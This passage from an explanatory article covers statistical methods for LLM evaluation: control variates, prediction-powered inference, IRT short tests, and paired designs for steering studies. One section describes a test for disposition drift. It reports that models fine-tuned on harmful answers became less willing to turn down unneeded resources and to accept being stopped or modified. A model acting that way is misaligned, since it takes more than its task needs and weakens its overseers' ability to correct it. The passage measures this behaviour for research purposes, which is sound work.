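3. On those same 100 items, the predicted pass rate was 57%.

The predictions were eight points too low on the sampled items, so the team adds eight points to the overall prediction and estimates a full score of 66%. Put another way, the sample was slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole, so the team raises the sample score of 65% by one point. Statisticians call a quantity used like this a control variate. The general formula is

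estimate = sample score + λ × (average prediction on all items − average prediction on sampled items)

This is the AIPW estimate described earlier when λ = 1 and the plain sample score when λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. The λ in gp-IRT instead sets how much of the predictions' bias ends up in the final score.

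The best λ depends on how closely predictions track real results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that predictions explaining a share R² of the variation in real results reduce the number of real results needed by about the same share, so an R² of 0.5 roughly halves that number. The rule assumes the team has predictions for many more items than it tests.

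As with AIPW, the tested items must be a random sample, so that their prediction errors represent those on the untested items. A fixed set of IRT anchor items can't replace the random sample, because the other items had no chance of being selected. If steering changes the model's behaviour mainly on items unlike the anchors, the change won't show up in the data. A team can still use IRT to make the predictions, as long as it draws the tested items at random.

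The questions don't need equal chances of selection. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, favour questions whose outcomes their prediction model is unsure about, while giving every question some chance of selection. They divide each prediction error by the probability of drawing that question, so an error on a question half as likely to be drawn counts twice as much. The predictions improve after each answer.

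The test used 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the older half used to fit the prediction model and the newer half to evaluate it. When the older models had complete records, the method's intervals were as narrow as those from uniformly sampling four to five times as many questions. The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with no decline for the newest models. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than exists for fixed subsets, but no test used fewer than about 240 questions.

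The fivefold figure may overstate the method's advantage, because the formula Wu and colleagues give for uniform sampling lets the number of questions vary by chance. For a model with 35% accuracy, this produces about 1.5 times the variance of a plain average over a fixed number of questions. They also say that the method can't be expected to beat uniform sampling without past results or other useful information.

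In a steering study, predictions reduce the number of items needed only if they predict the difference between the two versions. Chen and colleagues show that in a paired comparison the reduction depends on the correlation between predicted and actual differences, which can be low even when each version's score is easy to predict. An IRT model with no information about the steering vector makes the same predictions for both versions before it is given their answers, so it predicts no difference and the team needs just as many items. To support the two-point capability claim with 380 items, the team would need predicted differences that correlate at about 0.93 with the actual ones. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the requirement only from 2,320 items to about 1,800.

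Prediction-powered inference is more promising when marking the answers costs more than generating them. Suppose both versions write answers to all 817 TruthfulQA questions, an AI judge marks them all, and people mark a random sample. If the judge's item-by-item differences correlate at 0.8 with the human ones, people need to mark both answers to 261 questions instead of 463. With an unlimited supply of judged questions, the number would fall to 167. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for such analyses, warns that the usual intervals are less reliable in small samples. It also warns that they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a team can't keep adding human labels until the result becomes significant.

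### Checking the measurement against itself

These calculations assume that the test works as intended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a way to check this, based on the routine for checking a laboratory scale, which is to weigh the same object twice and then weigh something whose weight is known. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, and drift is a change in that tendency after someone modifies the model.

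The test has three sets of prompts. One tests whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these has 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each question. The third has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. A classifier labels each answer as aligned or not. The comparisons are paired, and the confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions, so six paraphrases of a question don't count as six independent items.

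For the null test, every model answered every question twice. The true difference between two samples from the same model is zero, even if the classifier is biased. In 120 such comparisons, the 95% interval excluded zero three times, which is consistent with chance. On the self-interest questions, two samples typically differed by about three points, so a study that ran each model once could easily report a three-point drift in an unchanged model.

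The models used as known weights were fine-tuned on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers making up a chosen share of the training data. Kaplan compared each one with a model trained on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning. This control matters because fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on correct advice alone lowered its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. A steering study could use a random vector of the same length as the steering vector as its control.

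With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-9B's alignment on the self-interest questions fell by 5 points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 15 when half were, 30 when three-quarters were and 43 when all were. The test therefore responds to real changes, and more strongly to larger ones.

For comparisons that found little or no drift, the table shows the smallest drift, in points, that the test would detect 80% of the time.

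| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The first row looks best partly because Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, which leaves little room for random variation. In the other two rows, detecting a five-point drift in self-interest would take between 50 and 140 questions instead of 30.

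On self-interest, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in the comparisons, and the classifier for 2% to 16%. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. Messing found that judges were the largest source of variance in a safety score, but the two results are compatible because one classifier marks both models in Kaplan's comparisons, so its strictness cancels out. But the classifier's share comes from having it mark the same answers twice, which tests its consistency and not whether another judge would see the same drift. A second scorer from a different model family did find every difference between harmful and correct training on self-interest that the classifier had found.

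When the test finds no drift, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. On self-interest, the model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful was within three points of its comparison model with reasoning on, but 30 points worse with reasoning off. A claim of equivalence therefore applies only to the configuration tested. A steering study that runs a reasoning model in one mode should not claim that capability or safety survived in the other.

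The drift study used five points as a reference for a negligible change, but did not formally fix this bound before the measurements. Before generating any answers for its predecessor, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale and wrote a prediction for every condition into the analysis program. Two conditions with known damage came out at −1.07 and −1.67, against predictions of −0.59 and −1.05. Because the predictions were on record, readers can see that the method got the direction and order of the effects right but badly underestimated their size.

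That study also tested a way of speeding up generation that preserves the model's output probabilities, so in theory it should not change the results. During development, this condition exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. The strength-zero run in the 2,000-response design provides the same kind of check on the steering code.

### Plans, item-level results and statistical software

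Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For the steering study, the plan would list the 920 items, the four candidate settings and the rule for choosing between them, both tests, the capability margin, and how to handle answers the scoring program can't read. It would also state that the capability test has 26% power, so readers would know in advance that failing to establish the two-point claim gives little evidence about whether steering caused damage.

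A plan still allows later corrections, such as the one Bhandari and Wade made to their marking program, and it lets readers see what changed.

Publishing the results for each item also lets other researchers check the analysis. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release the items, test conditions, responses and individual scores wherever law and ethics allow. It presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, as evidence that this is feasible. The archive stores the original question separately from the exact prompt the model received, so researchers can tell whether two results came from the same test.

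There is a very strong case for releasing this data for paired comparisons, because scores of 65 and 60 could come from 5 discordant items or 75. Reusing old answers also saves money. If the steering team already had unsteered answers to every item from the same software and settings, it could use the freed responses to test 1,300 MMLU items instead of 380, raising the power of the capability test from 26% to 59%.

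The archive is less useful for IRT calibration on some benchmarks because the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Publishing items also makes it more likely that future models will train on them, and some answers to safety benchmarks are dangerous. Kaplan made a sensible compromise by publishing the score and label of each reply but releasing most of the text only to researchers who ask. Scores and item numbers are enough to rerun a McNemar test.

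With item-level results, the analysis takes little work. The evalci library from Chandrahas reads a table where each row lists an answer's item, model and score, and it can import files from two common evaluation programs. One function call returns the difference, its confidence interval, a p-value and the number of items. Other functions resample whole groups of related items and correct for every comparison in the table, not just those the user wants to report.

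The library can still mislead a team planning a paired study. Its standard power formula treats the two models as independent, so for an increase from 60% to 65% it gives a sample size of about 1,470 items instead of 463. A simulation option allows for correlation between the models, but Chandrahas describes that setting as simplified and only indicative. The library also has no equivalence test, so the team itself has to compare the interval with its margin.

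*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) recommends a more ambitious analysis, the generalized linear mixed model. Like the Rasch model, it explains each result by the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty, but it treats the items as a sample from a wider population. The paper applies it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, the mixed model gives narrower intervals for accuracy on new questions than simple averages do, but requires more assumptions.

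The mixed model can also show where inconsistency comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, results tended to vary more between questions than between repeated answers to the same question, while the fallacies task showed the reverse. Adding new questions would therefore improve precision most on the penguin task, while collecting more answers to each question would help more on the fallacies task.

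A steering team should be careful with this method. If the model includes only a uniform steering effect across items, consistent gains and losses on particular items will be counted as answer noise, and the interval may be too narrow. With two versions and one answer per item, the team can't distinguish these item-specific effects from answer noise. The simple paired test works in either case, so it is the better main analysis for the 2,000-response design.

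### When an IRT short test is enough

Nobody can afford to give every checkpoint a preregistered study with thousands of items per claim. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that developers now report scores on 40 or more benchmarks for a major model release, and that they ran the same tests many times before release.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also show how much of this testing is redundant for ordinary models. In a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. Five benchmark scores were enough to predict a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model is worth testing further, but the error is too large to detect a two-point loss, and a steered model may not follow the usual pattern across benchmarks.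 They also note that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, which a predicted score can't.

IRT short tests suit the same kind of work, such as sorting a varied group of models or watching many checkpoints for a large change. Whether they reduce the total number of responses needed depends on how many tests the team will run. Calibrating TruthfulQA from scratch with 50 models takes 40,850 responses. Each later 100-item test saves 717 responses, so it takes 57 tests to make up for the calibration. With public calibration data, the team can avoid collecting most of those responses, but the calibration may still fit the new model badly.

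Researchers can often run the full benchmark to support a paper's claim about a particular intervention. Steering researchers usually run open models on their own hardware, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single token. Comparing two versions of a model on the full MMLU takes 28,084 such answers. Researchers can use short tests to search through layers and strengths, then run the full benchmark once with the final settings. If they tuned on questions from that benchmark, they should leave those questions out of the final score.

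The cost objection is much stronger for agent benchmarks, where one task can take hundreds of steps and a whole benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks. The team may then have to accept a wider margin and say so.

A small evaluation can also be more useful if it covers many behaviours. With 2,000 responses, a team could compare the two versions on 20 behaviours, using 50 items for each. It could then detect only changes of about 14 points or more in any one behaviour, but it might find serious damage that a study of truthfulness and MMLU would miss. Any behaviour that looked worse would need a second test on new items.
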